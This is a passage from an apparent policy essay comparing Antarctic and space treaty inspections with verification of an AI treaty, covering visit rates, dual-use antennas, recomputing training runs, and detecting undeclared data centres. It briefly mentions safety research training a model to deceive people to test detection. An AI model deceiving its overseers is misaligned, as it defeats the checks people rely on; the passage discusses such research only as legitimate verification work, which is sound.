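Inspectors do not choose stations at random. The Americans went to the Ross Sea in 2020 partly to see new construction. Where a government has good intelligence, targeting raises the chance of a visit to a suspicious site well above the average. It also lowers the chance for sites that nobody suspects. If half of all sites averaged one visit every five years and the other half had none, the overall average would still be 0.1 visits per site per year. But only 43 percent of sites would be inspected within ten years, compared with 63 percent if visits were spread evenly.

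The formula also leaves out deterrence. A 10 percent chance of exposure each year might deter a government from building a missile base of little military value, but the same government might accept a much higher risk for an AI system that it expected to decide a war.

How long the evidence lasts matters even more. An illegal runway would still be there ten or twenty years later, so inspectors who visit rarely still have a reasonable chance of finding it. The right value of *t* for a runway is its whole life, which may be 30 years. For a training run it may be a month, after which the chips look the same as before. Logs that the operator could not alter would lengthen that time. If the logs lasted a year, three random visits a year would give a 95 percent chance that an inspector arrived before they expired. But the inspector might discover the breach months after the model was finished,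 when someone could already have copied it.

Finally, an inspector who arrives in time may still miss the violation. If inspectors recognise a forbidden training run only half the time, they need 72 visits a year instead of 36 to have the same chance of catching it within 30 days. A later team in Antarctica might still find a weapon that an earlier one missed, but a training run may be over before the next visit.

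### When inspectors have to stay

The faster AI improves, the sooner inspectors need to find a breach. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they grow roughly tenfold in a year.

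A time horizon ten times as long does not make a model ten times as dangerous. The trend also reflects the work of large companies with huge numbers of chips, so a secret project with fewer chips would probably progress more slowly. The trend is a better guide to progress at an isolated AI facility, where researchers would work at or beyond the frontier with official permission.

At METR's rate, an inspector who visited such a facility once a year could find models able to do tasks ten times as long as those on the previous visit. Inspectors would need to make about ten random visits a year to have a 95 percent chance of arriving within a single doubling period, which is demanding but possible for a travelling team. The case for 36 visits rests on the stricter aim of catching a forbidden training run within a month, before it is likely to have finished.

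If inspectors made 36 visits a year and each took ten days, including the journey, they would spend nearly the whole year at the site or travelling. They might as well live there, as American inspectors did beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. An AI treaty should therefore require permanent inspectors at any facility where a breach must be detected within about a month, including any facility permitted to do the most dangerous work.

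Occasional visits could still be enough for smaller data centres, whose chips could not train a frontier model quickly. Giving each data centre a 95 percent chance of a visit within three months would require 12 visits a year, and a 95 percent chance within a year would require three. Even three would be about thirty times the Antarctic rate. Three visits to each of a thousand such data centres would total 3,000 a year, about the number of verification activities the International Atomic Energy Agency now carries out worldwide.

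## Research stations and equipment with military uses

Frequent visits help only if inspectors can tell permitted work from forbidden work, and in Antarctica they often cannot. The ban on military measures would cover a missile battery, but armed forces also want things that look like ordinary science, such as good satellite links and accurate charts of the sea floor. Article I of the Antarctic Treaty also allows countries to use soldiers and military equipment for peaceful purposes. Whether a satellite dish is legal can therefore depend on who uses its data, which an inspector cannot learn by looking at the dish.

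The United States relies on the exception for military staff. Air National Guard crews supply its remote polar sites, on flights that few people would call a military measure. Their work keeps the South Pole station open, along with IceCube, a neutrino detector in the ice. CSIS has urged Washington to buy the crews new C-130J cargo planes.

### What China could collect at Qinling

The best-documented dispute concerns Qinling, the Chinese station on Inexpressible Island that American and Australian inspectors saw half-built in early 2020. In April 2023, CSIS's *Frozen Frontiers* noted that the plans included a ground station with antennas for exchanging data with satellites. The position might let China collect signals intelligence (intercepted radio and electronic signals) from Australia and New Zealand, as well as telemetry (measurements that a rocket transmits in flight) from new launch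 sites in both countries.

Brian Hart, one of the CSIS report's writers, told VOA (2024) that China "can potentially" use some of the station's resources for military or intelligence purposes, but CSIS did not say that China was doing so. The same would be true of almost any large ground station's resources.

The evidence about intent is more general. A 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University calls mixing military and civilian work "the main way for great powers to achieve a polar military presence". This is a good reason for suspicion, since Chinese officers presumably read the textbook. The US Department of Defense judged in 2022 that China's dual-use facilities and research in Antarctica were probably meant, at least in part, to improve its armed forces, according to The Soufan Center's *A Geopolitical Blindspot* (2026). Neither the textbook nor the US assessment reports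 what any particular antenna at Qinling does.

China's Qinling station opened on 7 February 2024. Later satellite images in CSIS's *China Makes Progress on Its Fifth Antarctic Research Station* showed a working main building, storage tanks, warehouses, a small wharf and a concrete pad that helicopters might use. A new road led to the frame of a large structure in the zone China's published plans set aside for research, observation and satellite antennas. CSIS could not tell what some smaller foundations nearby were for, and the antennas were still only planned.

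The station now operates through the winter. Its director said that renewable sources supplied about half its electricity even in the polar night, according to People's Daily Online's *China’s newest Antarctic station achieves green energy breakthrough* (2026). Operating year-round would be as useful for collecting signals intelligence as it is for science.

China has denied this only in general terms. When a Chinese company won a contract to build antennas at another station, Zhongshan, Polar Journal reported that Chinese officials had given assurances that the country's ground stations are for civilian use only. Officials have also affirmed their respect for the Antarctic Treaty, according to a 2023 RAND study cited in the Lowy Institute's *What are China's long-term Antarctic ambitions*. These statements do not address the specific point about rocket telemetry, and they do little to settle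 the matter because a government could be expected to make them whether or not they were true.

### Is it a good place to listen?

Claire Young, a former analyst for the Australian government, thinks the alarm is overdone. In the Lowy Institute's *China has a fifth station in Antarctica*, she argues that Qinling would be an inefficient and unreliable place to eavesdrop on Australia or New Zealand. Many countries in Southeast Asia and the Pacific are closer, and some would be more hospitable. China could also eavesdrop using its growing number of satellites over Australia.

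Geometry supports her. Most rocket and satellite communications travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a transmitter that is both distant and low. Shortwave radio is an exception because it bounces off the upper atmosphere. A ground station has a clear line to a rocket at a distance *d* along the surface only if the rocket is at least R(1/cos(d/R) − 1) high, where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres, and d/R is in radians.

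New Zealand's launch site on the Mahia Peninsula is about 4,000 kilometres from Qinling, so a rocket above the site would have to be roughly 1,500 kilometres up to be in the station's line of sight. Rockets from Mahia usually release their satellites at about a third of that height. Qinling therefore could not receive telemetry from the launch itself, though it might pick up a rocket that flew south towards the pole. Launch sites in Australia's Northern Territory are much farther away, and a rocket above them would have to be over 7,000 kilometres up.

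The site is much better for communicating with satellites. A satellite in a low polar orbit circles the Earth about 14 times a day and passes near the South Pole each time, so an Antarctic dish can contact it far more often than a dish near the equator can. Young accepts that a ground station at Qinling would let China locate its maritime reconnaissance satellites slightly more accurately. She adds that accurate satellite positions also support research and logistics, and that the treaty allows this.

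Young's argument about eavesdropping is more convincing than CSIS's. CSIS is right that the equipment could have some military value, but the value Young identifies is small, and China would get it from an activity that is legal and common. Young thinks the military advantage is probably not large enough to justify putting the whole treaty system at risk by publicly objecting.

### Navigation stations, telescopes and lasers

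According to the same Pentagon report, China's four older stations could serve as reference stations for BeiDou, China's equivalent of GPS. A reference station is a receiver at a precisely known position. It compares that position with the one it calculates from the satellites' signals, and the operator can use the difference to correct small errors in the satellites' clocks and orbits. Glaciologists measuring ice movement and anyone guiding missiles by satellite both need those corrections.

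Antarctic reference stations matter less to BeiDou than they once did, because China has since gained stations in Africa and South America, according to the Lowy Institute's *As China’s space technology advances, Antarctica’s relevance may be frozen out*. The article also discusses several other fears, including that the telescope at Kunlun could help China target American satellites. But Kunlun has lacked the secure, high-capacity communications that a targeting system needs, and in winter it has depended on Australian scientific equipment for its power and satellite link.

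The communications part of this argument is getting weaker. In October 2026, a Chinese expedition said it had tested a domestic satellite internet service connecting the Arctic, Antarctica and the Tibetan plateau, according to Xinhua's *China's satellite internet links Arctic, Antarctica, Qinghai-Tibet Plateau for first time* (2026). The test does not show that Kunlun has a secure link, but it does show how a reassuring inspection report can go out of date even if the telescope itself has not changed.

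Another worry is that China could use Antarctic dishes to track missiles that travel partway around the Earth and approach the United States from the south. Such missiles are modern counterparts of the Soviet weapon that American lawyers disagreed about in 1967. The Lowy article argues that satellites could track them more easily, and that Chinese facilities in South America would be closer to them during their final glide.

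Lasers are an easier case, because inspection works well when the military version needs visibly different equipment. Scientists use lidar, which bounces laser light off the air to measure it, and some people fear that China could use it to blind satellites. The Lowy article points out that this would take a more accurate, or a larger and more powerful, device than a civilian lidar, and that inspectors or intelligence agencies could detect the difference.

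### Everyone else's antennas

Countries other than China also have Antarctic ground stations of various kinds, and Young lists the United States, Norway, India and South Korea among them. India's Bharati station has long received data from the country's civilian Earth-observation satellites and relayed it, the same service that critics fear from Chinese dishes. The American base at McMurdo uses Starlink, a commercial satellite internet network that Ukraine's army has relied on in its war with Russia.

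Western countries also have satellite navigation equipment in Antarctica. McMurdo has a permanent GPS receiver that contributes to an international scientific network, and the US military runs GPS. Norway's Troll station hosts a monitoring station for Galileo, the European Union's navigation system, which includes an encrypted service for governments. Russia has put equipment for its own system, GLONASS, at several of its stations.

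Troll also has a commercial satellite ground station. In his 2011 book *The Satellite War*, the Norwegian journalist Bård Wormdal argued that armed forces were benefiting from data received there and at a sister station in the Arctic. His complaint about Norway closely resembles the American complaint about China but got far less attention outside Norway.

Russia may be the clearest case of a country gaining military benefit from its Antarctic stations. The Lowy Institute's *Russia's Antarctic posture provokes* states flatly that the stations support Russian missiles and satellites. It still advises against invoking the treaty over this, because that would endanger the whole treaty system. A government that publicly accused Russia would also have to explain why its own navigation equipment was different.

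Any fair rule about these antennas would therefore restrict several countries that now complain about China. That is probably one reason the treaty's members have never agreed on such a rule.

### Soldiers nobody declared

The more serious American charge is Alexander Gray's claim that China keeps undeclared soldiers, and probably intelligence officers, at some of its bases. If true, this would breach the treaty even if they did only science, because the treaty requires advance notice of military personnel. The claim is also easier to check than the purpose of an antenna, since payroll records, an intercepted message or a defector could prove it.

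Gray offered none of these. Newsweek's China Decoded later asked the State Department what the United States wanted in Antarctica. In the reply it quoted, the department promised to use inspections to help verify compliance but did not repeat the charge. American inspectors had visited Zhongshan by then. The inspectors may have evidence that Washington is keeping secret to protect its sources, but other governments cannot weigh it without seeing it. The charge is also awkward because, as CSIS found, almost no country files the required information on military personnel.

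*Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), a study from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, finds that China's main economic interest in the region is fishing and other living marine resources, and that it may turn to minerals after 2048, when the mining ban becomes easier to review. The study also names rivalry with the United States as a motive, especially in space, where it says Chinese research facilities play an important role. This judgement about China's motives could be correct even if all staff and equipment at the Chinese stations complied with the treaty, since the United States also keeps its South Pole station partly for strategic reasons.

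### What "peaceful" came to mean in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty uses the word "peaceful" without defining it. The word can be read as non-military or as non-aggressive. Under the first reading, an army could not use a satellite reserved for peaceful use to plan its operations. Under the second, it could, as long as it did not threaten or attack anyone unlawfully.

The Soviet Union at first favoured the strict reading of "peaceful". In 1962 it proposed that the United Nations declare spying from satellites incompatible with the peaceful use of space. The United States had been photographing Soviet territory from orbit since August 1960 and did not intend to stop. In December 1962 Senator Albert Gore Sr., speaking for the United States, told the United Nations that "peaceful" meant non-aggressive and beneficial. He said a space activity should be judged by whether it was consistent with the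 UN Charter and other law, not by whether the military was involved.

The Soviet Union dropped its objection to spy satellites in 1963, once it was successfully flying its own. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty has a clause requiring exclusively peaceful use, but it does not cover orbit. In 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles and missile defences, each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of checking compliance, which included spy satellites.

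State practice therefore settled the dispute over "peaceful" uses of orbit in favour of "non-aggressive". This partly helped arms control, because spy satellites made it possible to count Soviet and American missiles without inspectors. The dispute is still open for the Moon. The treaty explicitly bans bases and weapons tests there, but it does not clearly cover a lunar telescope that studies galaxies and also tracks military satellites.

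### What inspectors can and cannot see

Inspectors can usually establish that a piece of equipment is present, and a good engineer can often work out what it is capable of. It is harder to determine how it is used, because the same antenna may download both ocean temperatures and a warship's position. The treaty does not explicitly entitle observers to read the messages. Young similarly points out that to "control" a satellite could mean anything from routinely checking its position to passing on targeting instructions. Even a complete record of use would not show why the government wanted the data.

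| Equipment | Scientific use | Possible military use | What a visit can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite ground station | Downloading weather and ocean data | Passing on surveillance data or targeting instructions | Size and capability of the antennas, but not who finally reads the data |
| Navigation reference station | Accurate positions for fieldwork | Accurate positions for ships and missiles | Very little, since both uses need the same measurements |
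| Telescope | Astronomy | Tracking satellites | Whether it can follow fast-moving objects and has a good data link |
| Lidar | Measuring the atmosphere | Blinding satellites | A good deal, because the military use needs more power or precision |
| Ocean sensors | Studying currents and krill | Helping submarines | Where the sensors are, but not which navy gets the results |

The last row shows that a navy could use real scientific measurements without any change to the instruments. The German Marshall Fund's *Polar Apposites* lists ocean mapping in support of naval access as one of other countries' security concerns about China. Young agrees that research at Qinling on sea depth and salinity could be relevant to future Chinese submarines.

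Publishing research results is a partial check on military use. Under Article III of the Antarctic Treaty, states agree to exchange scientific results and make them freely available, as far as feasible. If a station collects ocean data for years and publishes none, other governments can reasonably ask why. This check is less useful for AI, because publishing the results of dangerous AI research could spread the danger.

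### The same chips, three jobs

A data centre's use is harder to identify than a research station's. Its chips might be running a permitted service, such as a chatbot for a bank. They might be used for safety research, which can involve training a small model to deceive people to see whether a test detects the deception. Or they might be training a model that the treaty forbids.

Monitoring under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues starts with the broadest distinction, between running existing models and training new ones. One physical difference is the amount of traffic between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the same weights, while a service that answers separate requests usually needs less communication. The distinction has become less sharp because developers now train models partly by having them practise tasks, and the chips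 spend much of that time running the model.

Monitors cannot tell from the traffic whether a facility is doing safety research or trying to build something dangerous. If a treaty exempted "safety research" without defining it, the strongest states would decide what the term meant by doing as they liked, as they did with "peaceful" in orbit. A better treaty would define the permitted work by things that monitors can check, such as the amount of compute, the training method and where the finished weights stay.

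Scher and colleagues do this partly by limiting training compute. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is low by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. For runs in the monitored range, inspectors would also check that the developer used only approved training methods, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research.

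### How to check a workload

Yonadav Shavit set out much of the basic scheme for workload verification in 2023, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model). Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a model to read medical scans. The job needs 10^23 FLOP, so it falls in the monitored range. The hospitals have 1,000 chips that each perform about 5 × 10^14 operations a second in practice.

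The hospitals first declare to the monitors which chips they will use and for how long, and what code, data and starting weights they will train with. For each file they also hand over a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing even one digit of the file would change the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The declaration stops the hospitals from changing their account later without anyone noticing, though it does not prove that the account is true.

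Monitors can already calculate how long the job should take. At a combined 5 × 10^17 operations a second, the chips need 200,000 seconds, or a little over two days. If the hospitals had asked for ten days, they would have to explain why they needed nearly eight more.

Monitors need logs of the job as it runs. In Shavit's scheme, software built into the chips occasionally records a snapshot of the weights in memory for an inspector to retrieve later. Separate devices could record power use and the traffic between chips. These records can show that the chips were busy at a given time and that the weights were in a particular state. They are of little use if the operator can rewrite them, so both sides have to trust the recording equipment.

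After the run, the monitors divide the run into short stretches, each with a snapshot at the beginning and the end, and choose some at random to recompute. For each one, they load the first snapshot, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the second snapshot. If a fraction *f* of the stretches does not match the declaration, a sample of *k* stretches has about a 1 − (1 − f)^k chance of including at least one of them.

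If 1 percent of the run is false, monitors who repeat 300 stretches have a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. In a run of 10,000 stretches, that is 3 percent of the work and would take about 17 hours on 100 of the same chips. If only 0.1 percent is false, they would have to repeat about 30 percent of the run to have the same chance.

The last task is to compare the recomputed results with the recorded ones. Chips that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order, which causes tiny rounding differences. Over a long training run, these can grow until two correctly executed runs end with visibly different weights. Recomputing only short stretches limits the growth, but monitors still have to choose a tolerance loose enough to avoid accusing honest operators and strict enough for a match to be meaningful evidence.

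Researchers have made good progress on this problem for models that are already trained. In *DiFR*, published in November 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues had a trusted copy of a model repeat its work with the same random choices, then compared the two outputs. They could reliably tell when a provider had substituted a heavily compressed version of the model from no more than about 300 tokens (pieces of words) of output. This is encouraging evidence that monitors could confirm which model a data centre is running, but weaker evidence about training, where errors build up from one step to the next.

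A match shows that the declared chips did the declared computation. The monitors would still have to look at the data to confirm that the model was learning to read scans, and test the finished model to find out what else it could do. A match also provides no evidence about undeclared chips, which would have to be addressed by other methods.

### How ready the methods are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in 2025 by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Overlapping methods make sense because each can make up for faults in another. But Baker and colleagues warn that some of the technology still has to be built or seriously tested.

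Scher and colleagues are also cautious, describing remote attestation, in which a chip sends a signed report of what it is running, as still in its early stages. They want tamper-resistant controls on the chips, but would give inspectors continuing physical access until those controls exist. This is a problem for the plan by Andersson Sundén and colleagues to rely mainly on remote monitoring. If negotiators had to sign a treaty soon, they would be safer starting with resident inspectors and reducing their number as the instruments proved reliable.

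Two governments could run an early trial without a treaty. Each could declare a harmless training run on a few hundred chips and let the other's engineers try to confirm it. They would learn how often honestly declared runs fail the check, which negotiators will need to know and cannot work out from theory alone.

### Checking without copying

No company would agree to recomputation if it meant handing its weights and training data to a competitor's government. Scher and colleagues list the leak of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan. Hospitals would also worry about their patients' privacy.

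If sensitive files have to stay in the host's building, the recomputation can happen there, on a small sealed cluster with no outside connection. The operator would load the chosen snapshots, code and data. The cluster would repeat the work and release only agreed results, such as whether the stretches matched, how much compute they used and whether the method was on the approved list. The host would then keep or destroy the storage drives.

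In a precedent from nuclear arms control, American, Russian and International Atomic Energy Agency experts began work in 1996 on ways to confirm that a closed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the design of the weapon part inside. They built prototypes with an "information barrier" that hid the detailed measurements from inspectors and showed them only pass or fail lights. The project ended in 2002 without going into routine use, so it is better evidence that the idea is technically workable than that governments will rely on it.

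Both sides have to trust the sealed machine. The host fears that it will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear that it will report a match regardless of what it measures. One remedy is to supply several identical machines, let each side take apart some chosen at random, and use one of the rest. Experts can examine a simple plutonium detector fairly thoroughly. A modern AI chip is much harder to examine because it has tens of billions of transistors. The two sides might have to use older or simpler chips and accept a slower check.

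### Verification inside an isolated facility

An isolated facility would need all of this, as well as controls on how its models are used. The MIRI draft concentrates on preventing dangerous training, so that monitors do not have to judge every use of a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model could do catastrophic harm simply by running, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive measures. A facility built to develop and study such models would need those measures from the start.

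Recomputation could confirm that researchers had run the experiment they declared, but not that the experiment was wise or that a model's advice on chip design was going into a safety paper rather than a weapons programme. To check those things, the facility would need resident reviewers from several countries to approve experiments in advance and read the models' outputs. These reviewers would be judging purpose directly, which Antarctic inspectors have rarely had to do.

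A fixed compute limit would also allow more capable models over time, both inside the facility and elsewhere. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10^23 FLOP would produce a model about as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is well above the upper limit in their draft treaty. Monitors could verify a run's compute exactly and still allow a model that the treaty was meant to forbid. The draft restricts research into better training methods to prevent this, but a facility licensed to do advanced AI research would be a likely place to discover such methods.

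## Detecting what inspectors cannot visit

Recomputation cannot reveal undeclared chips, so governments looking for hidden AI work have to rely on what they can detect from a distance. Governments have had to do the same in orbit since 1967, because the Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons there but gives no one the right to check for them.

### Why nobody inspects satellites

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) gives two of the reasons for this gap: no one in 1967 could see a way to examine a satellite in space, and inspections on the ground might have exposed secret spy satellites. Both superpowers had such satellites, so neither had much reason to push for ground inspections. These would have been easier than inspections in space, because an inspector at the launch site could have held a radiation detector next to the payload.

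Governments use national technical means instead. Infrared sensors on early-warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engines. Radars and telescopes then follow whatever the rocket released and measure its height, path and any change of course. For example, the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists five years between 2017 and 2025 in which Russia put probable prototypes of anti-satellite weapons into low orbit, and says the four most recent followed orbits matching those of American national security satellites. One of the Russian satellites ejected an object during a weapons test.

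Sensors can also detect some emissions, such as radio signals. In the 1980s a NASA solar observatory picked up gamma rays from operating nuclear reactors on Soviet satellites. A warhead at rest gives off much less radiation, so trackers may know exactly where a satellite is without knowing whether it carries one.

### The missile that stopped short of an orbit

The Soviet missile that divided American officials in 1967 was a fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS. An ordinary long-range missile would have climbed in a high arc over the Arctic, where American radars could detect it. A FOBS missile went into a low orbit and could approach over the South Pole before a braking rocket dropped its warhead on the target. This gave less warning, and nobody could be sure where the warhead would land until the braking rocket fired.

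According to Time's *The Space Bomb*, American trackers followed eleven launches, starting on 17 September 1966, in which the Soviets tried to bring the payload down in less than one orbit. The trackers suspected a weapon from the start, but Washington took 14 months to say so. The Pentagon's *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967) records the announcement on 3 November, less than four weeks after the Outer Space Treaty came into force. Even then, Time reported, McNamara did not regard the evidence as definitive.

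McNamara argued that the weapon did not breach the treaty because it never completed an orbit, and this became the American position. Its practical merit was that radar could establish whether a payload had gone all the way round the Earth, whereas the United States had no way to establish whether it contained a nuclear warhead. Under a stricter reading of "place in orbit", Washington would have had to accuse Moscow of carrying nuclear warheads on its test flights, which it could not prove and which was very probably untrue.

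This left a loophole, and the Soviet Union kept a small force of these missiles on duty from 1969 until 1983. In 1979 the two governments agreed to ban fractional orbital missiles by name in SALT II, a treaty on nuclear missiles and bombers that the American Senate never approved. The State Department later condemned new Russian missiles under a different treaty but did not allege a breach of the Outer Space Treaty. The Space Review suggests that the 1967 judgment may be part of the reason.

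Drafters of an AI treaty will also be tempted to base a rule on what they can measure, since chips and electricity are far easier to measure than a model's capabilities. They would do well to specify at the start who may change the rule when someone finds a way around it. The FOBS loophole stayed open for twelve years before negotiators agreed on a text to close it.

### Cosmos 2553

Russia launched the satellite Cosmos 2553 in February 2022. It orbits about 2,000 kilometres up, in the inner Van Allen belt, where trapped radiation can damage electronics. American officials believe it is connected with a plan for a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, a bomb kept in orbit that could disable many satellites at once.

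Russia has said that Cosmos 2553 tests equipment under radiation. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025) records another Russian account, in which the satellite belongs to a radar surveillance system. Both could be true. According to the Berlin research institute SWP (2025), the American government rejects the first explanation because the radiation in that orbit, though very high, is not high enough to justify the tests Russia describes. Nobody outside Russia can measure the satellite's contents, so this argument infers them from its orbit, which anyone can measure.

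The first public reports, in February 2024, were muddled. Officials quoted by NBC described a nuclear-powered satellite, and The Space Review pointed out that the treaty allows those. But the White House said the system would violate the treaty, which suggested a bomb.

In April 2024 the United States and Japan put a draft resolution to the UN Security Council that reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the draft also called on states not to develop weapons of mass destruction designed for orbit. The Outer Space Treaty does not forbid developing such weapons. China and Russia proposed an amendment to prevent the placement of any weapons in space, but it failed. Thirteen of the fifteen members then voted for the draft, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it.

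The veto is weak evidence about the satellite. It looks bad because Russia was refusing to repeat a promise it had made in 1967, but Russia had long argued for a ban on all weapons in space, and it had political reasons to reject an American text whether or not it was building a bomb. The clause on development would have been even harder to check than the existing ban, since the work would take place in laboratories on the ground.

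Cosmos 2553 began to tumble during 2024. NV's *Secret Russian satellite for nuclear arms likely defunct* (2025), relaying a Reuters report, says that the tracking company LeoLabs detected the motion by radar and had "high confidence" in its finding by December. CSIS thought the satellite had probably stopped working. A private company could therefore tell from 2,000 kilometres away that the satellite was spinning out of control, while governments still disagreed about its purpose.

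SWP reports a consensus that Cosmos 2553 is not a live weapon, although some American media have said that it carries a dummy warhead. Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute in Geneva, was one of the first experts to identify the satellite. His best guess was that it was an experiment on shielding electronics. He told Breaking Defense that the American belief that the satellite is linked to a nuclear weapon was "nearly impossible to prove or disprove" (*Is Russia's Cosmos 2553 satellite a test for a future orbital nuclear*, 2024).

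### The warning of November 2026

The allegation has since become more specific. According to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026), a report published by the US Defense Intelligence Agency in October 2026 describes a Russian satellite in development that would carry a nuclear weapon. A month later, three German news organisations reported on a satellite called Sputnik-S. According to Meduza's summary of their account, *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026), Russia has kept the satellite, with a nuclear warhead, ready for launch near Moscow for several years, and intelligence agencies warned in early November that Russia could launch it within 60 days, a period that ends in early January 2027.

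The Russian embassy in Berlin called the accusations unfounded and said that Russia's space research was exclusively peaceful. According to *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026), Germany's foreign intelligence service and its military Space Command would neither confirm nor deny the reports. In *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, Podvig told Cole that the evidence of a nuclear plan was "extremely thin". He said that Sputnik-S was not new and had been reported as the delayed second satellite of a pair with Cosmos 2553, which the United States had eventually accepted carried nothing nuclear.

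Russia has a plausible motive for detonating a nuclear weapon in space. Stein (2026), in *Taking LEO Off the Board*, writes that Soviet and Russian planners have treated destroying American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war. Western armed forces also depend on satellites more than Russia's do. But the explosion would also damage Russian and Chinese satellites. Cole describes a study that modelled a one-megaton explosion over the South Atlantic and found that it could disable about 98 percent of satellites in low orbit within a week. Podvig adds that even a government that wanted such an explosion would have better options than keeping the bomb in orbit beforehand.

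The agencies may well know more than they have published. They cannot learn about a satellite in a building near Moscow by tracking orbits, so their information presumably comes from informants, intercepted messages or other secret sources. If Russia launches Sputnik-S, trackers will probably know its orbit within hours, but the argument about its contents could continue for years.

### Instruments that might settle it

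Physicists have begun to design satellites that could check other satellites for nuclear warheads. Danagoulian's design relies on the radiation already present in Cosmos 2553's orbit, where fast protons in the Van Allen belt would strike the uranium casing of a thermonuclear weapon and knock out neutrons. A detector on an inspecting satellite about 4 kilometres away could determine which direction the neutrons came from.

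Danagoulian calculates that the detector would register only five neutrons, on average, in 7.2 days. The chance of registering at least one is 1 − e^(−5), or just over 99 percent, and the expected number of false counts in that time is about 0.01. The method needs no permission, and American, Chinese and Russian satellites have passed this close to one another without causing a serious crisis. But it depends on protons in the belt, so it would not work nearly as well on a warhead in a lower orbit outside the belt.

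In Huber's method, the inspecting satellite would supply its own radiation by firing a narrow beam of gamma rays at the target. If the target held a warhead, the beam would split some of its uranium or plutonium atoms, releasing neutrons, and the explosives around the core would slow many of these in a recognisable way. Huber simulated inspections of Starlink, because a government could hide a warhead among thousands of similar satellites. Sixty-nine inspecting satellites could check all 7,852 Starlink satellites over five years, with a 90 percent chance of finding a single warhead.

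Checking a random tenth of them would take only 17 inspecting satellites. Each hidden warhead would have a 10 percent chance of being in the sample and, if it was, a 90 percent chance of being detected, for an overall chance of 9 percent. If a government had hidden five warheads, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.91^5, or a little over 37 percent. A government might accept that risk, particularly if it expected to use the weapons within months.

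Neither instrument has flown. Huber's also requires the satellite owner's consent, because it must come close to the satellite and expose it to radiation, although the dose is less than 1 percent of what the satellite would receive naturally in five years. Governments that could agree to this could probably agree to a check before launch, which would be much cheaper. Officials and experts met in Geneva in May 2026 to discuss ways of verifying the ban without reopening the treaty, according to the Secure World Foundation's *New Report Examines How to Verify the Outer Space Treaty’s Ban* (2026). It is sensible not to reopen the treaty, since renegotiating it could weaken the ban.

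### The traces of an undeclared AI site

An undeclared base in Antarctica would need supply ships, fuel for the winter and probably a runway, all of which would stand out with no towns or factories around them. An undeclared AI site needs chips, electricity, cooling and staff, but so do thousands of lawful businesses. Monitors would find it easier to spot a large data center than to work out which of many data centers was the undeclared AI site.

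Electricity is the hardest of these to conceal. Scher and colleagues say one H100 chip uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. A site that size needs heavy transmission lines, which are visible in commercial satellite images. Burying the cables would take a long time, and the digging would also be visible. Taking over an aluminium smelter would be a more promising way to hide the site, because a smelter already has the power supply. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every smelter to rule this out.

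Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the site must release through fans, cooling towers or a river, and infrared cameras can detect it. The owner might pass the site off as an ordinary data centre, but inspectors who went inside would know from the racks and cooling equipment what kind of building it was.

People can also reveal a hidden site. Besides researchers, a large site needs builders, electricians and cooling engineers, any of whom might talk. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice when a group of them disappears from view. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed a similar disappearance in 1942, when American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

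The next table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of training time and detection methods with the power the chips alone would use. Training time is how long a site would need to reach the draft agreement's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| H100 chips at the site | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | What might reveal the site to other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | Satellite images, power use, sales records, whistleblowers |
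| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | The same, plus investigations of smuggling |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | Sales records, smuggling investigations, whistleblowers; images help a little |
| 100 | 70 kW | 4 months | Sales records, smuggling investigations, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | The same, though a visit is less reliable |

Remote sensing works well for the top two rows. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. A site with 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in 12 days, using no more power than some large office buildings. Satellites alone could not enforce this limit, even on the first day of the agreement.

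Remote detection would work better against a more ambitious project. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit, would take 100,000 H100s about four months. If superintelligence requires training on that scale, an undeclared attempt would probably need a site too big to hide. If better methods make it possible with 1,000 chips, monitors will depend mostly on sales records and informants.

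### Keeping count of the chips

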